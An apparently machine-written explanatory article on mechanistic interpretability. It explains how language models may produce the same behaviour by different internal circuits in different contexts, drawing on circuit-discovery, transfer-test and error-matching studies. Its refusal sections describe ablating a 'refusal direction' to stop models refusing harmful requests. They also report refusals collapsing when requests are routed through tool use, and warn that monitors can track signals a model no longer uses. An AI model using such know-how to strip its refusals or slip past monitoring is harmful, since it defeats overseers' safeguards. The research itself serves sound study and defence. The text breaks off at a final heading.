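# When a Language Model Produces the Same Behaviour by Different Mechanisms in Different Contexts

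## Behaviours, mechanisms and contexts

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Software then picks one, appends it to the passage and runs the model again. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by how its internal parts work, roughly as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable code. Researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time, by identifying the parts that produce it and the information they pass to one another.

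Evidence now suggests that one behaviour can have several such accounts, although for some years researchers mostly assumed, often without saying so, that it had only one. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) lists arithmetic, factual recall, code generation and picking the right name in a sentence among the tasks for which a language model uses several distinct mechanisms. So an account based on one type of prompt may not hold for another, even when the model's answers look the same.

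### Inside a transformer

The models in question are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next in terms of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. The stream passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so the stream at any point is the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. The parts of the model can pass information to each other only through the residual stream.

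Each layer has two halves. The attention half contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. A head reads from the stream at earlier tokens and writes to the stream at a later one. How much it reads from each earlier token depends on how well a key computed at that token matches a query computed at the later one. The other half, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, small units that each respond to some pattern in the stream by adding a vector to it. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting both from zero, so head (9,9) is head 9 of layer 9. Heads, neurons and whole MLP layers are the model's components, and the numbers they produce on a given prompt are its activations.

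At the end, the model converts the stream at the last position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by 3.56, "Mary" is e^3.56, or about 35, times as probable. Interpretability experiments often measure this logit difference because it shows small effects that don't change the model's top choice.

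### Three behaviours and the mechanisms behind them

A behaviour is something a model observably does. A mechanism is the set of components, and the information passing between them, that causes the behaviour. Three behaviours come up often in research on changes of mechanism, and some can be defined much more precisely than others.

The tidiest example is naming the indirect object. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". It can do this by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small does the task. That model, from 2019, has twelve layers of twelve attention heads each and is tiny compared with those in general use today. Across 100,000 such sentences, it preferred the right name to the wrong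 one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, including "name movers" that copy the remaining name to the output.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found that two GPT-type models complete a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" in three steps. Early MLP layers add many attributes of Beats Music to the representation of the subject's last token. Information about the relation, ownership, moves to the final position. Attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's representation. When Geva and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer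 fell by up to 60%. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT-type models but attributes more of the recall to attention in the Qwen family. This is a difference between models, whereas a change of mechanism happens within one model whose weights stay fixed.

The third behaviour is refusing a harmful request, which developers train chat models to do. The model receives the request inside a chat template, fixed tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Refusal needs a working definition. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This test does not show whether the rest of the reply is harmful, so they also used a second model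 to assess that.

### Switching components off and swapping their activations

Watching activations shows what accompanies a behaviour. To find out what causes it, researchers have to intervene.

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see how the model's behaviour changes. The crude version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of their usual input, which is far from zero. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences of the same grammatical form that contained three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name appears at that position, but removes information about which name it is and whether it occurs twice.

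Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved one, and lets the run continue. If the probability of "Paris" rises relative to "Rome", that activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for each layer shows which layers carry the information that differs between the two prompts, so the result depends on the pair chosen. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" keeps the landmark the same and instead locates the parts of the model that track the language of the prompt.

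Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs it. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring one is enough, but corrupting only one changes nothing.

### Circuits and the faithfulness score

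Draw every component as a node, and draw an edge wherever one component's output reaches another through the residual stream. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. To test the proposal they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness score in a form that is now common:

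f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

m is a measure of performance, usually the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it matches the empty circuit. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for addition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17, worse than the empty circuit, on recalling which object was in which box.

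The figures for GPT-2 small make a convenient worked example. The full model's logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's fell short of it by 0.46, so m(G) = 3.56 and m(C) = 3.10. Wang and colleagues divided one by the other and reported 87%, with no baseline subtracted. Now suppose that the empty circuit scores 0.50. Then f = (3.10 − 0.50) / (3.56 − 0.50) = 2.60 / 3.06, or 0.85. If the replacement activations still gave away much of the answer, and the empty circuit scored 2.00, the result would be 1.10 / 1.56, or 0.71. And if they came from prompts with the two names swapped, the empty circuit might favour the wrong name just as strongly, at −3.56, which gives 6.66 / 7.12, or 0.94. (In a real experiment m(C) would move too; the sums hold it still to isolate the baseline.)

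*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often shift a circuit's faithfulness score significantly. Mueller and colleagues go further, arguing that the replacement prompt largely defines the task. If it swaps in a random name, the circuit has to explain how the model chooses between the right name and a random one, not how it produces the right name at all. Faithfulness scores from two contexts are comparable only if they use the same ablation and baseline.

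The score also doesn't show whether the model uses the same mechanism on every example. In the usual workflow, as Rai and colleagues describe it, a program rates each edge on every example in a dataset, averages the ratings, and keeps the top edges until faithfulness passes a target, generally about 0.8. This returns one circuit even if half the examples use one mechanism and half use another, and nothing in the procedure would flag the difference.

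### Estimating a direction: the case of refusal

Some accounts explain a behaviour by a direction in activation space instead of a list of components. The best-known case is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024. It is best read as a starting point, because later work has complicated it.

They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. At every layer, and at each template token after the instruction, they averaged the residual stream over each group and subtracted:

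r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This gave one candidate vector per layer and position. They kept the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts, meaning that removing it stopped refusals, adding it caused them, and little else changed.

Suppose the stream held only two numbers, and harmful prompts averaged (3, 1) while harmless ones averaged (1, 1). The difference is r = (2, 0). Adding r to the activation of a harmless prompt moves it to where the activations of harmful prompts lie. Ablating the direction removes the component of an activation x along r, giving x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. An activation of (2.5, 0.7) becomes (0, 0.7), which removes the number that separated the groups and leaves the other unchanged. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, ablating the real direction at every layer and position sharply reduced refusals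 of harmful requests. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the benefits of yoga.

The two groups of prompts differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses, and subtracting their means does not separate the two differences. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, reviews later work that does separate them by estimating a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the template tokens that follow it. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues instead used only harmful requests, and subtracted the mean for those the model answered from the mean for those it refused. The direction also seems to depend on the reason for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated a direction for each of 11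 kinds of refusal and found that they were distinct, with the directions for refusals on safety grounds closer to each other than to those for refusals for lack of ability. So when two studies report different refusal directions, the model may have changed how it refuses, or the researchers may just have subtracted the means of different groups of prompts.

### What can happen when the context shifts

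All of these accounts rest on narrow sets of prompts. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, and the refusal result was at first shown only for English. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching provides no evidence about prompts outside the distribution tested. Yet people use such findings to predict or control deployed models, which may be partway through a long conversation, have access to tools and be responding to a user writing in Portuguese. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a typical disappointment in which an ablation suppresses a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit behind it proves brittle on other inputs. Whether a finding holds in a new context depends on how that context affects the mechanism.

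A context shift changes something about a prompt, such as its wording, language, length, template or earlier turns, but leaves the task the same. Four things can happen to a behaviour when the context shifts.

1. Different components do the work. In GPT-2 small, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found little overlap between the circuits for matching a verb to its subject in differently worded templates. Little overlap does not settle the matter, though: Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted circuits that looked different for common and rare tokens and then worked about equally well on both.

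2. The same components receive different signals. Head (9,9) of GPT-2 small helps to name the indirect object whichever of the two names comes first. But Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that the information steering its attention differs markedly between the two orders.

3. The same mechanism runs at a different strength or threshold. Rodríguez and colleagues compared harmful requests in ordinary chat with the same requests put to a model that could call tools. Harmfulness stayed readable in the activations in both settings. With tools, however, it had to reach a much higher level before the model refused.

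4. The behaviour itself changes. If the indirect object's name also occurs twice, because a remark such as "Mary had a good day" comes just before John hands over the milk, GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. In the tool experiments Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing 94% of harmful requests in chat to refusing under 10% when told to act on them.

In the strict sense, a mechanism changes only when its components or signals change, and some cases are hard to classify. The tool experiments show a raised threshold and a drop in refusals, but in seven of the eight models they also show that partly different neurons feed the harm signal in the two settings. In other cases the method is too coarse to show whether the mechanism changed. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?". Earlier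 work on lists of two or three pairs had found that models look up the answer by its position in the list. With twenty pairs, position explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle of the list, and the model relied on other cues, such as the word "pie" itself. The model was clearly using different information, but the experiment swapped the entire residual stream at the last token, so it cannot show whether other heads had taken over or the same heads were reading something else.

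The four outcomes also differ in how easily a developer would notice them. Testing a model's outputs catches a changed behaviour, provided the tests cover the new context. It can miss a raised threshold if the test requests are all blatant. In the tool experiments, the gap in refusals was concentrated among the requests that registered as least harmful. Output testing cannot detect a change of components or signals while the answers stay the same. If the signal has changed, a monitor that reads the old one would be tracking something the model no longer uses.

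## Testing whether a mechanism carries over to a new context

To test whether a mechanism carries over, an experimenter takes the circuit found in one context and measures how well it explains the behaviour in another. Rai and colleagues did this for 136 pairs of contexts. Their procedure is worth copying, though a few of their choices affect how to read the results.

### The steps of a transfer test

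The experimenter first writes down the input-output relation that defines the task. If two prompts set different tasks, it is no surprise when a circuit works on only one of them. Defining the indirect-object task as "name the person who receives the object" excludes one of Rai and colleagues' variants, the passive "John was given a drink by", where Mary is the giver. "Output the name that occurs only once" excludes another, in which both names occur twice because Mary talks on the phone before John hands over the drink. A relation that covers all their variants is "of the people introduced at the start, output the one who is not a subject of the last clause".

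The next step is to write variants of the task that change one thing at a time. The study covered four tasks: naming the indirect object, entity binding (recalling which object is in which box), addition, and sequence completion (continuing a list of names that repeats). The researchers wrote 32 variants across these tasks and compared two variants only when they differed by a single change. Some variants made the task more complex by adding names, boxes or numbers. Some changed the syntax, such as the word order or which item on a list the question asks about. Others changed the domain, replacing "Mary" with "Person X" or box D with a purple box.

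A circuit can't explain a behaviour that the model doesn't show, so the experimenter then checks the model's accuracy on each variant. GPT-2 small got every addition wrong and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 29% of the simplest ones right, partly because both models split most longer numbers into several tokens. That left only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for addition. But the researchers applied this filter to whole tasks, so they kept GPT-2 small for every version of the indirect-object task, although it answered only 61% of the three-person prompts correctly. They acknowledge that a low score there may reflect difficulty and not a change of mechanism.

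The experimenter now finds a circuit for each variant separately, with the same method and at the same size. Llama-3.1-8B has about a million edges, and patching them one at a time would take at least one run per edge. Rai and colleagues therefore used EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which estimates the effect of patching each edge, for all edges at once. For each edge, it takes the difference in activation between the original prompt and a corrupted one, and multiplies it by how sensitive the output is to that activation, averaged over several points between the two prompts. They kept the top 5% of edges. The corrupted prompt also supplies the activations for everything outside the circuit. For entity binding, the corrupted prompt was always the same list followed by a question about a box not on it.

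Comparing the lists of edges is not enough, because a circuit can share almost everything with a good one and still lack something essential. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, reports that an automatic method returned a circuit with at least 90% of the components of the hand-built circuit for naming the indirect object, yet its faithfulness was 0.

Instead, the experimenter scores every circuit on held-out prompts from every variant. If C_i is the circuit found on variant i and D_j is the set of test prompts for variant j, the number to look at is

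shortfall (i → j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

This test compares two circuits on the same prompts. Subtracting one circuit's score on the new prompts from its score on its own prompts, f(C_i, D_i) − f(C_i, D_j), could show a drop even if the mechanism hasn't changed. The two sets of prompts differ in the denominator of the faithfulness score and in how hard they are to explain with a circuit of that size, and either difference could cause the drop.

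Some shortfall will appear by chance, because the test set is finite. To estimate how much, Rai and colleagues drew two random resamples of a variant's 200 test prompts, scored the variant's own circuit on both and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the noise floor. A transfer fails only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The floors ranged from 0.013 to 0.219, with a median of 0.056. The researchers discarded one further pair, involving coloured boxes in Qwen, because its floor was about 1.22. The empty circuit did almost as well as the full model on those prompts, so the denominator of the score was close to zero.

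This noise floor is probably too low, because it was estimated by resampling only the test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran the whole discovery process on 100 resampled datasets and got substantially different circuits. In Rai and colleagues' data, circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts shared only 58% of their combined edges. A shortfall just above the floor is therefore weak evidence.

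### What happened across 136 pairs

Of the 136 pairs, 43 transferred both ways, 86 transferred one way and 7 transferred neither way. Three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, which had the most variants, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

| Task | Models | Variants | Pairs | Noise floors | Pairs that transferred neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the indirect object | 3 | 7 | 21 | 0.030–0.096 | 4 |
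| Entity binding | 2 | 17 | 101 | 0.055–0.219 | 3 |
| Addition | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.013–0.031 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.028–0.075 | 0 |

Sequence completion transferred in both directions throughout, with no shortfall above 0.02. Nearly all the one-way transfers were in the first two tasks, where they made up roughly two-thirds or more of the pairs. The few in the addition task had shortfalls of at most 0.03, which counted as failures only because that task's floors were so low.

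For example, each entity-binding prompt lists eight objects and their boxes, then asks what is in one of the boxes. In one variant the question is always about the first box on the list, and in another it is always about the eighth. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the eighth-position circuit scored 0.93 on its own prompts, and the first-position circuit scored 0.27 on them. The shortfall is 0.93 − 0.27 = 0.66, three times the largest noise floor for any variant in the study. In the other direction, the first-position circuit scored 0.80 on its own prompts, and the eighth-position circuit scored 1.22 on them. The shortfall is 0.80 − 1.22 = −0.42, so this transfer counts as successful and the pair as one-way.

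A score of 1.22 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen if ablation removes components that work against the right answer. Mueller and colleagues report two measures over a range of circuit sizes. One rewards higher faithfulness without limit, and the other adds up the distance from 1, so that scores above 1 also count against a circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the distance measure when the aim is to explain the model's full algorithm, including cases where the behaviour is undesirable. A transfer test has the same aim. By distance from 1, the two circuits are about equally good on the first-position prompts (0.22 and 0.20 away), so the verdict on this pair doesn't change, though the choice of measure matters more in other cases.

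### Reading a one-way transfer

When a circuit transfers in only one direction, a change of mechanism is one of several possible explanations. The simplest alternative is that the harder variant needs everything the easier one needs, plus something extra. In Llama, the circuit for three-person prompts scored 0.98 on two-person prompts, better than the two-person circuit's 0.90. The two-person circuit scored 0.57 on three-person prompts, where the three-person circuit scored 0.98. The model may well use one mechanism for both, with some parts it doesn't need for two-person prompts.

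A circuit may also fail in a new context because it was poor to begin with. Qwen's circuit for two-item lists with a full stop between the items scored 0.53 on lists with a comma, where the comma circuit scored 1.10. But the full-stop circuit scored only 0.45 on its own prompts, while the comma circuit scored 1.07 on them. Circuit discovery probably went badly on the full-stop prompts, and the punctuation made little difference to the model. A circuit should be shown to work in its own context before anyone draws conclusions from its failure in another.

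The model may also use two mechanisms, both contained in the circuit that transfers. Rai and colleagues therefore count a pair as evidence of distinct mechanisms only if transfer fails in both directions.

The evidence for those seven pairs varies in strength. Replacing names with letter labels, so that "Mary and John" become "Person X and Person Y", broke transfer in both directions in all three models. The evidence is fairly convincing in GPT-2 small, where the shortfalls were 0.27 and 0.13 against a floor of 0.04. It is also fairly convincing for Llama's first- and eighth-position circuits, where the shortfalls were 0.39 and 0.18 against a floor of 0.12. The other two entity-binding pairs also involve the last position on the list, in line with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that models rely on different cues at different points in a long list. But one of them barely qualifies, with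 a shortfall of 0.059 in one direction against a floor of 0.053. The other qualifies because Qwen's eighth-position circuit scored 0.96 on third-position prompts, where the dedicated circuit scored 1.08. If circuits were judged by how close they score to 1, the transferred circuit would match the model better than the dedicated one, and this pair would move to the one-way column.

Even in these seven cases, the mechanisms are only partly distinct. The edges that both circuits include make up 30% to 48% of all the edges in either circuit, compared with under 3% for random edge sets of the same size.

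### Why a good score on mixed prompts does not show a single mechanism

The usual workflow finds one circuit per dataset, even when the model uses several mechanisms on it. To test whether such a circuit could still score well, Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from tasks that clearly have little in common.

Llama's addition circuit, found using only addition prompts, scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. A circuit found using only entity-binding prompts scored 0.60 on binding and 0.12 on addition. The researchers then searched for a circuit using an equal mix of both kinds of prompts, with the same total number of prompts and the same circuit size of 5% of edges. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding. Someone who saw only those two scores might conclude that the model uses the same mechanism for both tasks.

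Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. The procedure had combined the two circuits because it averages each edge's ratings across prompts. Suppose edge A has a rating of 8 on addition prompts and 0 on binding prompts, edge B has the reverse, and edge C has a rating of 3 on both. Over an even mixture, A and B average 4 each and C averages 3, so the procedure selects A and B ahead of C, even though only C contributes to both tasks.

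The same thing happened in the other nine combinations of model and task pair that they tested with EAP-IG. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, whereas single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. In Llama, the mixed circuits stayed close to the dedicated ones across most proportions, so the mixture didn't have to be even. But mixing tasks doesn't always produce a circuit that works on both. With a cruder attribution method, the same half-and-half mixture of addition and binding gave a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on binding.

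A transfer test needs a separate circuit for each variant and a control from an unrelated task, since a circuit may transfer only because it contains parts that the model uses for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that this is usual for circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers. They extracted such circuits for six tasks in five models and removed each one. For circuits found with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied greatly between prompts. The neurons common to at least half the prompts typically made up about 4% of any one prompt's circuit.

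Circuits made of edges do better on specificity (−0.17 and 0.12), but an unrelated circuit does not always score near zero. In Qwen, the circuit for naming the indirect object scored 0.47 on two-item binding prompts. An unrelated circuit might therefore do as well as the circuit from the same task in the worked example, which scored 0.27.

### Grouping prompts before looking for circuits

Rai and colleagues' remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, sorts the prompts by how the model processes them and then finds a circuit for each group. They compute EAP-IG ratings for each prompt separately and keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total. They then compress each prompt's pattern of edges to 20 numbers and group similar patterns with a standard clustering algorithm, which isn't given the task or variant each prompt came from.

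Grouping the prompts works well on coarse differences. On mixtures of up to four tasks, every group in all three models contained prompts from a single task. Within tasks, the results were mixed for the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction. The groups matched the variants for all of the indirect-object prompts and for 87% to 99% of the binding prompts, compared with 50% for random assignment. The groups' circuits matched the variants less consistently. In four of the seven cases, different groups' circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth case showed a weaker pattern. Random splits of the same prompts also gave a boundary in two of the seven. For the 129 pairs that transferred in at least one direction, grouping was not consistently better than splitting at random.

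These within-task results were also helped by the researchers setting the number of groups to match the number of variants. When the algorithm selected the number, it typically made ten groups where there were two or three variants. The grouping also depends on how broad the mixture of prompts is. When the prompts came from four tasks, Llama's first- and eighth-position binding prompts fell into the same group, although they were among the clearest failures of transfer. The method also inherits any errors in the attribution ratings, and it has no established way to assign a new prompt to a group, which monitoring a deployed model would require.

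*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* goes further and proposes defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would settle which variants belong together, but by definition no task could then have two mechanisms, so it would be impossible to ask whether a behaviour's mechanism changes between contexts. For someone studying a behaviour such as refusal, it seems better to define the task by what the model should do and treat the groups of prompts that share a circuit as a finding about it. The paper also acknowledges that there is no principled way yet to tell which templates share a circuit.

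### Checking the model's mistakes

A circuit can pass all these tests and still misrepresent the model on the prompts the model gets wrong. Faithfulness is usually averaged over prompts that the model mostly gets right, so the circuit's behaviour on the model's mistakes barely affects the score. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) split the test prompts into those the full model answered correctly and those it got wrong. For each group, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, which for the second group meant the same wrong answer.

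Four circuits for naming the indirect object in GPT-2 small, one hand-built and three discovered automatically, were tested by replacing the activations outside each circuit with their averages. The circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15% of the errors. Because the model erred on fewer than 1 prompt in 100, that circuit would still agree with it on about 98.8% of all prompts.

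Rare errors during discovery do not fully explain why circuits match a model's wrong answers less often than its correct ones. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38% of the prompts used to find the circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80% of its correct answers and 54% of its wrong ones. Near-ties may also contribute, because models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and a small disturbance can then change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close to a tie, the gap shrank or vanished in several of the science-question settings but persisted for every indirect-object circuit. The pattern did not hold in a task about completing the documentation of a Python function, where one circuit matched 69% of the errors and 66% of the correct answers.

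The researchers then searched for what the hand-built circuit was missing and added 63 rules, each restoring one attention head at one position in the sentence. On 26,000 fresh prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size raised agreement on errors to at most 41%, and tilting the output towards the wrong name raised it to 20%. Some of the restored heads carried information about the object that changed hands. When the researchers replaced the object's contribution with that of "snack", as if John had given Mary a snack instead of a bone, the expanded circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Which object is given has no bearing on who receives it, so a circuit built to explain correct answers need not include this information, but it helped determine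 which prompts the model got wrong.

A language model often makes more mistakes in a new context. GPT-2 small got 32% of the prompts wrong when a remark about Mary on the phone came before the gift. By Rai and colleagues' test, the ordinary two-person circuit carries over to those prompts, scoring 0.61 against the dedicated circuit's 0.56. But the score is an average, so it doesn't show whether the circuit fails on the same prompts as the model. If the circuit fails on different prompts, it will predict correct behaviour on some that the model gets wrong, where a warning would be useful.

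An experimenter can use the same runs to check whether a circuit reproduces the full model's errors as well as its correct answers. For each variant, the experimenter sorts the test prompts by whether the full model answered correctly, then reports the circuit's agreement with the model on each group and the number of prompts in each. Doing this at several circuit sizes guards against picking one that makes agreement look unusually high. Zhang and colleagues regard matching errors as necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient, since a circuit could reach the same wrong answer by a different route.

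## Ruling out differences that the method itself creates

Two circuits for the same behaviour nearly always differ, even when both come from the same kind of prompt. To tell whether a change of context changed the mechanism, a researcher therefore needs to know how much the circuits would differ without that change. Recent work suggests that two circuits can share almost nothing and still produce the same behaviour.

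### Many circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for circuits that perform the indirect-object task and overlap as little as possible. They attached an adjustable switch to each of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. An optimiser then set the switches so that few edges stayed on, those edges could do the task alone, and the remaining edges could not. After finding one circuit, they ran the optimiser again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges.

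Both circuits ranked the right name higher on every test prompt. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Twenty runs without the penalty, differing only in their random starting points, gave circuits that averaged 99.95% accuracy, but only 20 edges appeared in all twenty circuits.

Ordinary discovery methods are also unstable, though less so. ACDC, a widely used one, visits edges one at a time, working back from the output, and deletes each edge whose removal barely changes the result. The order in which it visits the heads within a layer is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues varied that order, they got circuits that averaged 353 edges and had only 174 in common. EAP, the simpler predecessor of EAP-IG, returned different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping in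 equivalent examples can yield a substantially different circuit.

The order in which ACDC visits edges can change which ones it keeps. Suppose edges A and B carry the same information to the same place. If ACDC visits A first, it deletes A because B still carries the information, and it must then keep B. If it visits B first, it deletes B and keeps A. Méloux and colleagues point to another cause, which also affects other methods. An edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt, even when researchers measure it exactly. Averaging over a limited number of prompts leaves some of that variation in, so a tiny difference in an edge's rating can decide whether it passes the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit.

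Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If the contributions of individual edges roughly add up, a circuit's output is approximately their sum. The number of possible 1,000-edge circuits in GPT-2 small has more than 1,900 digits, so vast numbers of them must have nearly the same total. The remaining differences are small enough, relative to the model's margin between the two names, that they don't change which name it favours.

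This argument shows that many subgraphs can do the task. Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that the model has many mechanisms for it, all active in ordinary use. That step seems doubtful to me, because their optimiser looks for any set of edges that gives the right answer when every other edge carries zero, and the model never runs in that state. One of their circuits has just three edges, running from the input through the first MLP layer to head (10,7) and on to the output, and it is right 86.7% of the time. But it reaches only the head's value input, which determines what the head passes on. Nothing reaches the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, so the intact model presumably doesn't find the name this way.

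A narrower question can have a unique answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, studied GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differ from one another only in their random seed. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads whose activations, when copied from another prompt, make the model give that prompt's answer. In each of those five models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed this test. In GPT-2 small no pair passed, and the smallest sufficient set had three heads. These are real differences between equally accurate models, but the number of heads needed depends on the threshold for passing. At a threshold of 95%, the number for one model went from two to three and back during the second half of its training.

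### Copying common and rare words

To find out whether circuits that look different do different things, it helps to start with a change of context that cannot alter the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied word frequency. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a sixth, ten more, and then the first five again. A model that detects the repetition continues with the sixth word. The words' meanings don't matter, so replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the task.

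They sorted lowercase English words into four bands by how often each occurs in the training text of Pythia, a family of open research models, and matched the bands for word length. A control condition mixed the bands in proportion to training frequency. For each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they generated three new datasets per condition and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits.

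Comparing only the edges would have suggested that the models treat rare words specially. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the overlap was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them, where 1 means identical edges and 0 means none in common. Circuits for rarer words were bigger in the four larger models. Circuits also transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than the other way round. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rarer ones.

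Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the edges that all five conditions shared, added the edges found in only one band, and measured accuracy on every band. If the edges found only in the rare-word band were specialised for rare words, they should have helped mainly on rare words. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, whereas the same number of random edges added 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. The single-band edges were also not reproducible, since only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three extractions from their band.

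A home advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained, and it was statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the ablation method, because it disappeared when they ablated with zeros. I am cautious about this explanation because zeros also left the three largest models barely able to do the task. When they ablated with averages instead, the advantage was no longer significant, but it was larger in those three models, at 5 to 7 points.

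The evidence for a shared core is stronger. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges that appeared in all five recovered much less, only 14% in the largest model. This would make sense if the network had several interchangeable routes and each extraction kept only some of them. The edges common to all five conditions also include the known mechanism for copying. In this mechanism, some attention heads record which token came before each token, and "induction heads" use that record to find an earlier match and copy what followed it.

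Finally, the researchers took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt, swapped it into a run on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, within half a percentage point of the rate for swaps inside one band. They made these swaps at late layers, though, where the stream may already hold the answer. The result shows that the model represents its answer in the same form for common and rare words, but it is weaker evidence about how the model computes that answer.

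One remaining difference was that the largest model's running guess at the next word settled considerably later for rare words than for common ones. The smaller models showed the same difference to a lesser degree. Bayat Makou and colleagues could not identify the cause.

### The replication and its limits

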